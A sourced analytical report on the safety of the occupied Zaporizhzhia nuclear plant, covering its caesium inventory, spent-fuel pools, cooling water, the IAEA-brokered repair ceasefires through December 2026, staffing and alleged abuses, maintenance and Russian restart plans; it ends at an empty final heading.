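A Zaporizhzhia reactor core that ran for three years at full power would still hold about 365 petabecquerels of caesium-137 four years later. (A petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second.) The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, released about 85 petabecquerels, less than a quarter of what the core would hold, and that Fukushima released between 6 and 20.

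Fukushima's three damaged reactors released roughly 1 to 3 per cent of their caesium. The same share of one Zaporizhzhia core would be about 4 to 11 petabecquerels, or at most an eighth of the Chernobyl release. That would be a grave regional accident, with evacuations and lost farmland.

The comparison with Fukushima could overstate or understate the danger. Zaporizhzhia's containments are much larger than Fukushima's, and the slow heating would give people time to leave. But all six reactors depend on the same power supply, so more than one could fail, and a containment damaged by weapons would hold back less radioactive material.

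### The spent-fuel pools

The spent fuel pools need a separate assessment because they are open at the top and may hold more fuel than a reactor core. All of that fuel is at least four years old, and much of it is older, but it still gives off decay heat, as the fuel in the reactors does. If a pool lost its cooling, this heat would warm the water, which would evaporate and eventually boil.

The plant's best defence is the extra water it added to all six pools in the summer of 2026. In a pool with a surface area of 60 square metres and a heat load of 0.5 MW, each extra metre of water would take about three days to boil away.

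A pool that lost all its water would be far more dangerous. The metal tubes that hold the fuel contain zirconium, which can burn in air if it gets hot enough, and a fire could release a lot of caesium. Older fuel is much harder to ignite because air alone may keep it cool enough. But in 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that they could not rule out a fire even years after a reactor's final shutdown, because damage might block the flow of air. Zaporizhzhia's tightly packed racks also restrict that flow.

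Losing electricity would not drain a pool quickly. Only a leak or a blow heavy enough to break the pool's structure could do that, and the pools are inside the containments. Fukushima's pools were outside the containments, and even there the fuel in the Unit 4 pool stayed under water, despite fears at the time that the pool had boiled dry.

### Cooling water without the reservoir

The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir in June 2023 was less dangerous for the plant than it first appeared, because the reactors had stopped nine months earlier. Russian forces controlled the dam, and Russia and Ukraine blame each other for destroying it.

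Zaporizhzhia now gets rid of its unwanted heat through 12 sprinkler ponds, which spray warm water into the air so that some of it evaporates and the rest cools. The plant's 11 wells, dug in 2023, replace the lost water. Together they must have supplied about 250 cubic metres an hour in the summer of 2025. The IAEA gives that figure for each well, but the same report gives a total of up to 300 for these wells and two older ones.

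Even the lower figure is plenty. Evaporating about four tonnes of water an hour would remove all the decay heat that the Way–Wigner formula gives for the six cores. The pools and other equipment also need cooling, but the plant still had up to 270 cubic metres an hour left over, which it pumped into the channel that feeds its other water systems. However, the well pumps need electricity, so a long station blackout would also stop the water supply.

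The large cooling pond beside the plant, which no longer cools the reactors, has been shrinking since the loss of the reservoir. Between late May and late August 2025 its level fell by 57 centimetres to 13.43 metres, and IAEA experts saw sandbanks appear.

The critical water level in the inlet channel, which used to be open to the pond, is 12 metres. Below that, the pumps that supply cooling water to each reactor's main transformers would stop. The plant would then have to bring in outside power through its backup transformers, and if those failed too, it would lose grid power even with a power line working.

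The plant has dealt with this for now. The dam it reported finishing in August 2025 separates the channel from the pond, and pumps move water across it to keep the channel at about 14 metres. By the end of that month the channel was full enough that the plant switched off some of the wells.

Another channel, at the neighbouring coal-fired power station, caused more immediate trouble. On 10 July 2025 its water level fell too low for the pumps that draw from it, and the nuclear plant had to find water elsewhere for its fire protection system.

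The plant's water supply would not be enough for a restart. A reactor at full power must remove about 2,000 MW of heat that it cannot turn into electricity. Removing it by evaporation would take about 3,000 tonnes of water an hour, ten times what all 13 wells supply. The IAEA has concluded that the plant lacks the water to cool six operating reactors.

In June 2025 the plant's managers described a plan for a pumping station that would refill the pond from the Dnipro and support one or possibly two reactors. They had finished the design but had not chosen the exact site, and they expected to build it only after the war.

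## How do the local ceasefires for repairs work?

For each local ceasefire, Russia and Ukraine agree with the IAEA to stop firing around one damaged part of the Zaporizhzhia plant's power supply, while the war continues elsewhere. The IAEA brokered nine of these ceasefires between October 2025 and 5 December 2026, and at least seven ended with a connection restored. The clearest failure was in June 2026, when crews worked on the main line, the Dniprovska, but a damaged substation kept it out of use.

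### From a failed line to a working one

The plant's power lines cross the front, so neither side can inspect or repair a whole line alone. When the Dniprovska line failed on 24 March 2026, the plant's managers and Ukraine's grid dispatcher each discussed repair plans with the IAEA. Repairs on only one side may not restore power to the plant. In February 2026, the backup line, Ferosplavna-1, was live again within two weeks of failing, but its electricity could not reach the plant. The remaining damage was in the switchyard of the neighbouring coal-fired power station, on Russian-held ground, according to the IAEA's *Update 342* (2026).

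The Agency then proposes a ceasefire area to each government. For the truce of October 2025, Grossi suggested two zones, one after the other. The first, with a radius of 1.5 kilometres, was for repairs to the Dniprovska line in Russian-held territory, and the second, of similar size, was for Ferosplavna-1 on the Ukrainian side, according to an Associated Press report carried by UNN. In January 2026, the proposed zone was around a point about ten kilometres from the coal-fired station's switchyard, according to the IAEA's *Update 336*.

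Reaching an agreement usually takes longer than the repair. In autumn 2025, the plant had been without outside power for 25 days when Grossi announced the truce, and crews restored the supply five days later. In 2026, the ceasefire for the 18-day August–September outage began after 16 days, and the one for the outage that ended on 5 December began half a day before the outage ended. Some of the time before a ceasefire must go on assessing damage and finding parts rather than negotiating.

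Once the shooting stops, teams clear mines, which took two days at the coal-fired station's switchyard in February 2026. IAEA experts then went in and saw damaged breakers, disconnectors, current transformers and cables. The IAEA reported that technicians replaced or refurbished the key components, partly with equipment from elsewhere in the yard.

Ukraine's grid operator supplies the crews for repairs on the Ukrainian-held side of the river. The IAEA team stationed at the plant can watch repairs on the Russian-held side, but for the January 2026 repair the Agency sent another team from Vienna to the front line, according to its *Update 337*. Although the observers cannot stop anyone from shooting, they can tell each government what the crews are doing and whether the work is finished, so neither has to rely on the enemy's account.

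Switching the line back on, the last step, also needs both sides, because Ukraine's grid has to supply the electricity and the plant has to accept it. On 5 December 2026 the ceasefire began at 6 a.m. Moscow time. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said that his operators were working with Ukrainian specialists and that the outcome was uncertain, Xinhua reported. Energoatom said the line was reconnected at 5.46 p.m., according to The New Voice of Ukraine. If that was Kyiv time, reconnection came less than 13 hours after the ceasefire began.

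### The nine ceasefires

| Ceasefire | What crews worked on | Time from failure to repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–23 October 2025 | Dniprovska, and cables of Ferosplavna-1 | 30 days | Dniprovska failed at least briefly by the end of 2025, and again on 24 March 2026 |
| November 2025 | Ferosplavna-1 | At least six months | Its link to the plant failed in mid-December |
| 28–29 December 2025 | The link between the coal-fired station and the plant | Two weeks | Ferosplavna-1 failed at another point on 2 January |
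| January 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | About 17 days | Failed on 10 February, after about three weeks |
| 27 February–5 March 2026 | The coal-fired station's switchyard | 23 days | First known interruption on 14 April, after 40 days |
| From 5 June 2026 | Dniprovska | About four months, by Russia's account | Still out of service in December |
| 5–7 September 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | 18 days | Failed for 15 hours on 8 November, after 62 days |
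| From 15 October 2026 | A 330 kV installation near the coal-fired station | At least 26 days | Ferosplavna-1 failed on 8 November |
| 5 December 2026 | Ferosplavna-1 | 10½ days | In service on 6 December |

The October 2025 truce ended what was then the plant's longest blackout. It was agreed on 18 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025). Crews began repairing the backup line while the area around the main line still needed demining, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Repairs to the Ferosplavna-1 line required another truce in November, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports local ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia NPP to restore power line*.

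Repairs to the backup line, Ferosplavna-1, have often lasted only weeks. The line depends on many cables and switches on both sides of the river, and a truce usually allows repairs to only one part. The December 2025 repair restored the connection between the plant's switchyard and the coal-fired station's, according to the IAEA's *Update 335*. Four days later, military activity damaged the line about ten kilometres away, so poor workmanship is not the obvious reason that repairs are short-lived.

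Some repairs also restore less than the plant had before. The backup line, Ferosplavna-1, normally reaches the plant from the coal-fired station by two separate routes. In March 2026 the switchyard was too badly damaged to reconnect both, so crews restored one, and a single fault there could now cut the supply. The repair still allowed the plant to disconnect its main line for several hours of scheduled maintenance on 6 March, the day after the backup line returned, according to the IAEA's *Update 344*.

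The October 2026 ceasefire was for strengthening the plant's connection to its last power line, which was still working. Drone strikes on the coal-fired station on 19, 20 and 27 September had damaged transformers that carry the plant's power supply, h.ua reported. The IAEA expected the repairs to take several days, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. The repairs may have made later faults less likely, but they did not prevent total losses of power on 8 and 25 November.

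### Why the Dniprovska line was still down in December

Because the March 2026 damage to the Dniprovska line was above the river, the truce had to cover both banks, and technicians from both sides had to take part, according to Business Recorder (2026). The truce took 73 days to arrange.

Fighting continued on the ceasefire's first day, 5 June, according to Al Jazeera's *IAEA brokers localised Ukraine ceasefire to allow nuclear plant repairs*, and the plant lost its backup line for 15 hours. Reported injuries to Russian military personnel then delayed the demining, and Grossi consulted both sides to keep the ceasefire in place, according to Particle.news' *IAEA Monitors Demining to Enable Urgent Repairs on Zaporizhzhia Power Line*. Counter-IED Report's *Ukraine* says IAEA staff began monitoring the mine clearance on 7 June. The EU told the Board that month that recent events had affected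 how the ceasefire was carried out, according to the EEAS. Repairs started around 19 June, two weeks after the ceasefire took effect.

Russia and the IAEA give different accounts of what happened next. In The Straits Times' *Brokered ceasefire comes into effect for repairs at Ukraine’s occupied nuclear plant* (2026), Likhachev says a second line was repaired on 23 July but not reconnected because the Ukrainian authorities did not act. He must have meant the Dniprovska line. Two days later, according to World Nuclear News, Grossi told the Board that crews had worked on the line in June but it was unavailable because of damage at a substation.

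Both accounts may be partly right. The line's northern end is in Ukrainian-held territory, so Ukraine would have to reconnect it, but a damaged substation would prevent this even if Ukraine were willing. Grossi's explanation deserves more weight because the IAEA inspects Ukraine's substations and has less reason than Likhachev to blame Kyiv. Grossi did not say who caused the damage. Russia has repeatedly struck Ukraine's grid, so a Russian attack is the most likely cause, a possibility Likhachev does not mention.

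In late November the IAEA was still calling for an agreement to repair both the line and "its associated substation", according to World Nuclear News. The line may have been damaged again since July, or the June work may have been incomplete.

Local ceasefires are poorly suited to repairing substations. Crews can mend a broken cable in a few days, but replacing a large transformer can take months, and the new one is as exposed to attack as the old one when the ceasefire ends. To restore the Dniprovska line permanently, Ukraine would need either a long pause in attacks on the substation or enough air defence and concrete to protect it without one.

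### Who says the other side is blocking repairs

Ukraine and Russia have each accused the other of leaving the plant without power on purpose. In September 2025, two days into the month-long outage, Energoatom said the occupiers were deliberately not connecting the plant, UNN reported. A year later, Likhachev made almost the same accusation against Ukraine over the Dniprovska line. Ukraine had not responded publicly when The Straits Times reported it.

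Russia presents itself as the side that wants repairs. When power failed on 20 August 2026, the plant's press service stressed that the damage was in territory controlled by Kyiv, according to Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026). The location does not establish who broke the line, and a Russian attack is plausible because Ukraine holds the northern bank. Before the December truce, The New Voice of Ukraine reported in a headline that Russia had proposed a ceasefire. But the IAEA had announced on 26 November that it was already working with both governments on one, so the proposal does not show that Russia started the process.

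Ukraine bases its case on Russia's occupation of the plant. After the December reconnection, Energoatom repeated that the plant can operate fully and safely only under its lawful operator. The EU blamed the loss of the Dniprovska line on Russia's military activity, and Britain told the Board in June that Russia's invasion had created the conditions at Ukraine's nuclear sites, according to Farrey. This is a strong argument about who is responsible for the danger, but it doesn't show which side delayed a particular repair.

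Grossi's statements are also weak evidence of how Russia and Ukraine behaved in the talks. He thanks both sides almost every time, which helps a mediator who will need both governments again in a few weeks. In spring 2026, according to the IAEA, he said both were engaging constructively on the Dniprovska line and hoped repairs could start "in the near future". The truce followed about two months later.

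### Why both sides agree to repairs but not to wider protection

Grossi explains the ceasefires by saying that a nuclear accident would be in nobody's interest. Russian troops and plant staff would be the first people exposed, and Ukraine would have contaminated land on both sides of the river. This gives both governments a reason to agree to repair truces, but it doesn't explain why they haven't agreed to a permanent protection zone, which would also make an accident less likely.

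Russia and Ukraine accept repair truces largely because they give up little by doing so. Their armies hold fire for a few days in a few square kilometres of a front that runs for hundreds of kilometres. No border changes, and no garrison has to leave. Wider protection would force a decision about who controls the plant. Russia rejects a demilitarised zone and Ukraine demands that Russian troops leave, according to h.ua. The United States and Russia have each proposed arrangements for running the plant, and Ukraine opposes both, Rostampour writes.

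The task is also easy to define, because the plant and the grid operator can both tell from their instruments whether a line is carrying electricity. The "maximum military restraint" that Grossi regularly asks for has no such test and no end date. Each side would have to trust the other for months, with drones overhead that neither can always identify.

The IAEA helps because each side can deal with it without accepting the other's claim to the plant. Ukraine can tell the Agency when Ukrainian crews will be ready without recognising Rosatom as the operator, and Russia can arrange access to the site without conceding that it is Ukrainian. Another organisation might manage this, but the IAEA already has engineers at the plant and inspectors at the substations, and both governments had negotiated with Grossi for years before the first repair truce.

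Both sides also benefit from the repairs. Each repair keeps the plant connected to Ukraine's grid, which supports Kyiv's position that the plant is Ukrainian. Russia saves scarce diesel and protects equipment it hopes to run one day. These benefits may motivate the two sides as much as fear of an accident does.

Apart from the Dniprovska case, the time needed to agree a truce does not clearly depend on whether the plant has lost all outside power. After the three total losses that led to truces, agreement took 25, 16 and 10 days. When another line was still working, it took about two weeks in December 2025 and again in January 2026, and 17 days in February. If fear of an accident determined the timing, agreement should have come much faster after the total losses. The cases are few and the damage varied, but they suggest that practical arrangements matter at least as much as urgency. The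 decline from 25 days to 10 may also mean that the two sides have become used to the procedure.

The two governments took 16 days to agree to the truce of September 2026, which lasted about three days. Grossi told the Board that the plant's diesel had fallen to little more than a week's supply and that staff were running its cooling pumps only intermittently. The governments agreed before the fuel ran out, which supports the view that neither wants an accident, but neither moved quickly enough to keep the supply from running low.

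### Do the truces make attacks cheaper?

One objection to the repair truces is that they make attacking the power supply less risky for the attacker. An army that expects the IAEA to arrange a repair within two or three weeks can hit a line or a switchyard with less fear of causing a nuclear accident, and can then be thanked publicly for letting the crews in. Because the IAEA does not say who caused the damage, the attack also does little harm to the army's reputation.

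The timing gives this objection some support. Drones struck the coal-fired station 12 days after the September 2026 repair, and total losses of power became much more frequent in 2026, after the truces had become routine. However, the increase was partly because the plant had only one power line for most of the year. Attacks on its power supply began in 2022, long before the first repair truce. Russia has also struck many Ukrainian substations that no local ceasefire protects, so it clearly attacks the grid even without the prospect of an IAEA repair.

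The truces probably cause few attacks, but they don't prevent new ones. Refusing to arrange them might discourage attacks, but it would be dangerous because the plant would have to rely on its generators in the meantime. It would make more sense to ask both sides not to attack repaired equipment for a fixed period, say three months. The Agency could then report any new damage as a breach of a specific promise. It would still struggle to prove who was responsible, and an army that wants to keep the option of attacking the grid would have good reason to refuse such an agreement.

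### The talks on diesel

When the power lines are down, only diesel can keep the plant supplied while a truce is negotiated, so Grossi has also tried to arrange fuel deliveries. In late August 2026 he warned that the plant could face a station blackout within about ten days unless it regained a line or received more fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The line came back first, but reserves were still low in mid-October. On 5 December Grossi again called on both sides to work with him "in good faith" on properly monitored deliveries, Xinhua reported.

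A ceasefire for diesel deliveries is harder to agree on than one for repairs. The generators use the same kind of fuel as army trucks and many armoured vehicles, and Russian troops are based at the plant, so Ukraine has reason to worry that tankers given safe passage would supply those troops. Russia has reason not to let outsiders count its fuel. Deliveries also have to be repeated, whereas a repaired power line may work for months.

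IAEA staff could reduce the first problem by measuring each delivery and the level in the tanks, then comparing the amount of diesel used with the generators' running hours. But the plant has kept the IAEA team out of its diesel store, so an agreement on deliveries would need better access than Russia has so far allowed.

The IAEA learned of the 1 December delivery through the plant's report, not its own observation. It is unclear whether Grossi's talks contributed to the delivery.

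## Has the IAEA influenced how the Zaporizhzhia plant is run?

The IAEA most clearly influenced how the Zaporizhzhia plant makes steam. It urged the Russian-controlled managers to install boilers so that no reactor had to stay hot to supply it, and the last hot reactor cooled down in April 2024, after the boilers arrived. The Agency had much less effect on staffing. It also advised against restarting any reactor during the war, and none has restarted, but the plant lacks the water, power lines and staff to run one anyway.

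### The dispute over hot shutdown

Ukraine's regulator, the SNRIU, began ordering reactors into cold shutdown before the IAEA had anyone at the plant. Its orders of August 2022 and February 2023 covered every unit except Unit 5, which it added on 8 June 2023, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Nuclear regulator orders to transfer last power unit of Zaporizhia NPP* (2023). The Kakhovka dam had collapsed two days earlier. LB.ua (2023) reported that the regulator said the plant could no longer meet the rules on emergency cooling and expected the reservoir to empty within days.

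The June order went to Energoatom, which did not control the plant. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians impede switching Zaporizhzhia NPP Unit 5 to safe cold shutdown mode* (2023), the SNRIU complained that the Russians would not let Ukrainian staff cool Unit 5. The regulator asked the IAEA for help, according to Media Center Ukraine. In Ukrinform's *Violating operation requirements for ZNPP unit 5 may lead to accident*, Energoatom later said that all efforts had failed despite the IAEA's involvement.

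The plant's managers replied that neither the law nor the technology required cold shutdown, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA 'strongly encouraging' options to allow cold shutdown of all Zaporizhzhia units* reported in July. The legal claim depended on ignoring the Ukrainian regulator. The technical claim was stronger, because the plant used steam from the hot reactor to treat liquid radioactive waste and had no adequate substitute.

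The IAEA therefore made a request that was easier to grant, urging the managers to install an external boiler. The boiler would let them cool the last reactor without losing their steam supply, and they could install it without accepting that a regulator in Kyiv had any authority over them.

For the rest of 2023 the managers switched steam production between reactors. They heated Unit 4 on 24 July, which Energoatom called a grave breach of the operating licence in *Moving ZNPP reactor unit No. 4 to a "hot shutdown" state* (2023). Three days later they cooled Unit 5, but only for maintenance that workers cannot do on a hot reactor, according to the IAEA's *Update 176* (2023). In August a water leak in Unit 4 forced them to cool that unit and heat Unit 6 instead, according to the IAEA's *Update 178* (2023). The leak came from a hairline crack in a weld. The IAEA reported that Unit 6 also had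 minor leaks in October.

That month the managers went further against the IAEA's advice and heated a second reactor for the winter. But they had also sent technical requirements for an external boiler to possible suppliers and expected to install one in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 188* (2023).

### Why the last reactor cooled down

The plant said it cooled Unit 4 because the heating season had ended. Enerhodar's season ended on 1 April 2024, and the reactor reached cold shutdown on 13 April, according to the IAEA's *Update 223*. The season explains the timing well but not the whole change. In 2023 the plant kept one reactor hot all summer, when the town's heating was off. In the winter after Unit 4 was cooled, all six reactors stayed cold and boilers on the site supplied the heat, according to the IAEA's *Update 258* (2024).

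Between the summer of 2023 and the winter of 2024, new equipment took over some of the heat and steam supply from the reactors. The first of three large diesel boilers for Enerhodar started on 17 November 2023, and the plant then decided to cool one of its two hot reactors, the IAEA reported. In early 2024, four diesel steam generators began supplying the steam for waste treatment. After that, Unit 4 stayed hot mainly to heat the town, according to the IAEA. Once the town no longer needed the heat, the plant had no more need to keep the reactor hot.

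The IAEA says it recommended the steam generators. It made public appeals in July 2023, before the plant approached suppliers, which fits this account. But the managers also had their own reasons to buy the equipment. A hot reactor needs more cooling water, which had become scarce, and the leaks kept forcing them to switch units. They might have bought the generators without any advice, though perhaps later.

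The IAEA's advice most likely helped produce a solution that also suited the Russians. Ukraine's order alone had met open refusal. Ten months after the order for Unit 5, the plant was in the state the SNRIU had demanded, without Russia having to obey the SNRIU.

### From 11,500 employees to about 5,000

The plant had 11,500 staff before the war. By February 2024 the Russian operator employed 4,500 and was considering another 940 applications, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

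The pressure on staff began soon after the seizure. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The nuclear option* (2026) reports that Rosatom sent administrators, mostly from its Balakovo plant on the Volga, who replaced the Ukrainian management and took command of the remaining workers. One witness said there were about ten at first and they did no maintenance as such. Another said they monitored the Ukrainian staff.

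Russia later began imposing citizenship on employees and forcing them to sign contracts with the new operator, a source at Energoatom told AFP. The Russians set several deadlines, the last of them 1 January 2024. From 1 February they barred anyone still employed by Energoatom from the plant. The remaining staff were former Energoatom workers who had taken Russian citizenship and signed Russian contracts, and workers sent from Russia, Modern Power Systems reported.

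The plant told the IAEA team that every position was filled. When Grossi visited a week later, managers told him that staffing was sufficient for a plant in shutdown and that recruitment was continuing, according to the IAEA. The second answer is more believable because, the IAEA reported, 100 to 150 people from Russian nuclear plants were still working there in rotation in spring 2025 to fill vacancies.

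Grossi raised concerns that the cuts were compromising safety, according to *Russia Bars Ukrainian Operators From Zaporizhzhia* (Davenport, 2024). Russia kept its ban on the Ukrainian operators. It wanted a workforce that accepted its control of the plant, and the IAEA could offer no technical fix that would meet this demand and keep those operators.

Russia's own count of the plant's employees fell by 365 between August and November 2025, its sharpest drop, according to figures collected by Bellona. The plant was then reorganising on Rosatom's model and moving some maintenance workers to outside companies. Many of the 365 may therefore have kept doing the same work for a different employer.

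The plant has acknowledged that the war makes recruitment harder. On 12 May 2026 it replaced eight-hour shifts with 12-hour ones, mainly so that workers would not have to travel at night under threat from drones. Its chief engineer was reportedly killed two months later. Longer shifts reduce the danger on the road but leave workers more tired, and the IAEA could hardly recommend accepting either risk.

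### Reports of detention and torture

The most serious allegations about the treatment of staff come from Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes. Its *Seizing Power* (2025) accuses Rosatom of complicity in the torture and persecution of civilians, including plant workers. The group found at least seven illegal detention sites in and around Enerhodar and counted at least 226 detainees, according to RBC-Ukraine. That number includes residents of the town as well as plant employees. Detentions increased sharply in late September 2022, after Russia's annexation vote.

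Kyiv Independent's *Human rights activists count 7 torture chambers* reports that Roman Koval, the group's head of research, said Rosatom representatives took part in the campaign to make employees sign contracts. Novaya Gazeta Europe quotes an allegation that civilian specialists sent by Rosatom took part in torturing staff who disagreed with them.

An earlier study by Truth Hounds drew on interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, photographs, video and documents, which together are substantial evidence that abuse was widespread. Investigators have more difficulty establishing what particular Rosatom officials knew or did, because they cannot work freely in an occupied town and many witnesses have good reason to stay anonymous.

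The IAEA is poorly placed to determine whether the allegations are true, because its team has no power to search a detention site or protect a witness. But the allegations bear directly on its work. An operator who fears arrest may hesitate to report a fault or question an unsafe order. The third of the Seven Pillars is meant to prevent this, so a plant can fail to meet it even when the control room has enough staff.

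### What the team could learn about qualifications

In February 2024 the IAEA team visited all six control rooms and looked at the operators' permits. The IAEA reported that many of the operators were exchanging their Ukrainian licences for authorisations from Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator. Later that month, Rostekhnadzor's local head told the team that his office had received 143 applications and approved 91, according to the IAEA's *Update 215* (2024).

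The plant was also extending operators' authorisations to all six units, which made it easier to fill a shift with fewer people. The team watched some of them train on simulators for reactors other than their own, according to the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024). The practice isn't reckless, especially while all six reactors are shut down, because they share a design. But each unit has its own history and quirks, which operators from other units don't know.

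The permits and training sessions showed that a system for qualifying staff existed, but not how strict it was. To find out, the IAEA would need to see examination results and talk to operators without a guard nearby, and the guards have sometimes prevented such conversations.

### Maintenance and spare parts

The IAEA reported in June and September 2025, in almost the same words, that maintenance was going on but was not yet as comprehensive as it would expect under normal conditions. In early 2024, the SNRIU had complained that the plant had no comprehensive maintenance plan for that year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA stresses importance of maintenance at Zaporizhzhia*. By 2025, the plant had plans that the IAEA team could check against the work.

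The IAEA team saw real maintenance being done. In the spring of 2025, the plant serviced pumps, valves, motors and electrical equipment in Unit 1's three parallel sets of safety systems, one set after another. The previous autumn, workers had welded a small leaking pipe at the same unit and checked the repair with X-rays or a similar method.

It also saw signs of neglect or ageing. On 12 May 2025 the experts noticed loose screws on some emergency diesel generators at Units 2 and 3, and signs that someone might have worked on one of them. The plant agreed that the screws should not have been loose but denied that anyone had done any work. In several units the team found deposits of boric acid, which can be a sign of a leak because operators dissolve the acid in the reactor water to absorb neutrons.

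Some of the problems come from cold shutdown. The team found condensation on the walls and floors of several reactor halls and early corrosion on unpainted surfaces, which the plant attributed to the reactors being cold. The IAEA did not consider these problems dangerous in the short term. Cold shutdown is still the much safer choice, but the longer the plant stands idle, the more protection it needs against damp.

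The war limits how much the managers can do. In March 2024 they postponed work on safety systems and electrical equipment at Unit 1 until the backup power line was working again. In 2025 they put off maintenance on part of the main switchyard for the same reason. Not every delay is a sign of neglect, because an operator with one working power line is right to be cautious about taking equipment out of service.

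Spare parts now come from Russia, but a significant number of those the team saw in the plant's stores in 2025 dated from before the war. The older parts may still be good, but their presence makes full shelves weak evidence of a working supply chain. The team still couldn't visit the central warehouse.

The plant has added three mobile diesel generators, which the IAEA team saw in March 2025. One had passed a test without load. None was in regular service because a Russian organisation was still designing the connections, but the plant said it could use temporary cables in an emergency. Two of the six older mobile generators were off site, at a substation and a water pumping station, and the plant said it could bring them back within half an hour.

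Bellona's nuclear adviser, Aleksander Nikitin, is much more critical of the maintenance. He wrote in 2026 that people often describe it as occupational therapy, meant to keep employees busy and persuade senior management that the plant is preparing to restart. That description is too sweeping, since pumps and generators need servicing even when the reactors are off, but it fits the turbines better. The plant planned to finish maintaining the turbine departments of all six units by the end of 2025, although no turbine will be needed until a reactor restarts.

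### Russia's plans for a restart

In autumn 2024 Grossi told the Board that, in line with the Agency's advice, no reactor would restart while the conflict endangered the plant, according to Ukrinform's *ZNPP reactors should not be restarted until war ends*. The IAEA calls this its "understanding", which does not make clear who has agreed to what and is weaker than a written promise from Rosatom.

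Russia has meanwhile worked on licensing the plant for a restart. The IAEA reported that Rostekhnadzor told its team on 9 June 2025 that a two-week inspection of Units 1 and 2 was under way, before a decision on whether to license them. The team learned that the inspection covered 22 questions about nuclear safety and that such licences normally last ten years, with a possible ten-year extension.

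The team also learned that the plant would probably have to meet licence conditions on outside power and cooling water before either reactor could leave cold shutdown. The IAEA has stressed both problems for years, but any competent regulator would have raised them, so the conditions are not good evidence of the Agency's influence. Rostekhnadzor would also decide for itself whether the plant had met them.

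Russia issued the two licences in December 2025 and February 2026. The IAEA's governing bodies do not recognise Russian ownership of the plant, so the licences have no standing with them. The licences may still matter in practice, because they let Rosatom tell the Russian government that the war is the only remaining obstacle.

In September 2026, Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, told reporters that he had approved a written plan for bringing the plant to power and that Rosatom would turn to it "at the slightest opportunity" once the military risks were gone, RIA Novosti reported. He said those risks were growing and blamed Ukrainian strikes.

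Rosatom and the IAEA therefore both say that the reactors should not restart until the danger ends. Russia gives up very little by agreeing. The plant's wells cannot supply enough water for an operating reactor, and it had one power line, down from ten. Its managers estimate that generating electricity would take 7,000 to 7,500 workers, at least 2,000 more than they have. The IAEA's advice will be tested only if the fighting stops and Rosatom wants to start a reactor before these problems are solved.

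Russia has been fairly open with the IAEA about some of its preparations. Managers discussed the proposed pumping station in June 2025 and said that they would also have to remove the new dam in the inlet channel before any reactor could run. But they gave the team no details of any plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid.

Keeping information about a Russian power connection from a nuclear safety team is strange, because a second source of electricity would make the plant safer. But the connection would also let Russia use the plant's output and weaken Ukraine's claim to it. Military secrecy may be part of the reason too, since a power line could be targeted if its route were published.

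### Grossi's talks with Putin and Rosatom

Grossi has raised the Agency's concerns directly with Putin, in St Petersburg in October 2022 and in Sochi on 6 March 2024. Likhachev attended the second meeting. Grossi described the Sochi talks as "professional and frank" and said he had stressed the risks at the plant and repeated his call for military restraint.

The last reactor cooled down five weeks after the Sochi meeting, but the meeting probably didn't cause it. The steam generators were already working by then, and the end of the heating season was close.

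Likhachev is the more useful contact for daily matters because Rosatom controls the managers who decide about maintenance, access and repairs. Grossi has discussed the rotation of the IAEA team with Likhachev. On 6 December 2026, the day after outside power returned, Likhachev announced that he would meet Grossi in Russia later that month, according to the news channel Moscow 24.

Talking to Rosatom gives Grossi a way to reach the people in charge, but it also lets Rosatom appear as the plant's natural operator. Grossi says he must talk to both sides to reduce the danger of an accident. That is a good defence as long as he keeps the talks to safety, but it would be harder to sustain if they turned to a restart under Russian licences.

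### The plant in the peace talks

The plant's future became part of the American-led peace talks in 2025. A 28-point American plan, which leaked that November, proposed restarting the plant under IAEA supervision and splitting its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine.

The plan did not define supervision. Supervision could mean little more than giving the present IAEA team better access, or it could include a veto over starting a reactor. The Agency does not license power plants, so even with a plan to share the electricity, someone would have to decide before any restart whether the regulator was Ukraine's SNRIU or Russia's Rostekhnadzor.

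In late December 2025, Zelenskyy described a revised proposal to journalists. The United States wanted a joint company owned equally by itself, Ukraine and Russia, with an American manager. Ukraine preferred a company owned equally by itself and the United States, with half the electricity going to Ukraine and the United States deciding what to do with the rest. This would have allowed the United States to supply Russia without Ukraine having to accept Rosatom as a partner.

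Russia had another arrangement in mind. *Kommersant* reported that week that Putin had told business leaders about discussions of joint Russian-American management, without Ukraine.

None of these ideas had settled the matter by early December 2026. Rostampour wrote in September that Ukraine opposed both the American and the Russian proposals. Russia still held the plant, and Likhachev was describing its restart as a Rosatom project. Nikitin doubts that Russia will give up the plant voluntarily and points to regular military exercises on the site, some inside its buildings.

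The proposals also assume that there will be electricity to share. The planned pumping station would support two reactors at most, so an equal split might at first give each country half the output of one reactor, or about 475 megawatts. Nikitin thinks the plant will most likely be so badly damaged that nobody can run it without extensive reconstruction.

### What the IAEA asked for and what happened

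| Request or advice | Response | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Find another source of steam | Four diesel steam generators in early 2024 | IAEA advice, scarce water and leaks in hot units |
| Put all six reactors in cold shutdown | Done on 13 April 2024, ten months after the SNRIU's last order | The new boilers, with the end of the heating season deciding the date |
| Keep enough qualified staff | Energoatom workers barred, some vacancies filled from Russia | Russian choice |
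| Let staff speak openly | Often possible, but guards sometimes prevented it | Russian security controls |
| Carry out full maintenance | Regular work, still below normal completeness in 2025 | The war, slow supplies and probably fewer skilled staff |
| Explain plans for the Russian grid | Managers called them confidential or said they had no information | Probably political and military secrecy |
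| Do not restart a reactor during the conflict | No restart by December 2026, but licences issued for two units | Too little water, power and staff, with advice secondary |

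## Did the presence make an accident less likely?

The IAEA's presence probably made an accident at Zaporizhzhia somewhat less likely, but nobody can say by how much. The best evidence is the ceasefires for repairs, which began three years after the first experts arrived. There is little sign that the experts deterred attacks, and the equipment the IAEA sent to Ukraine seems to have gone entirely to other sites.

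### What the IAEA claims

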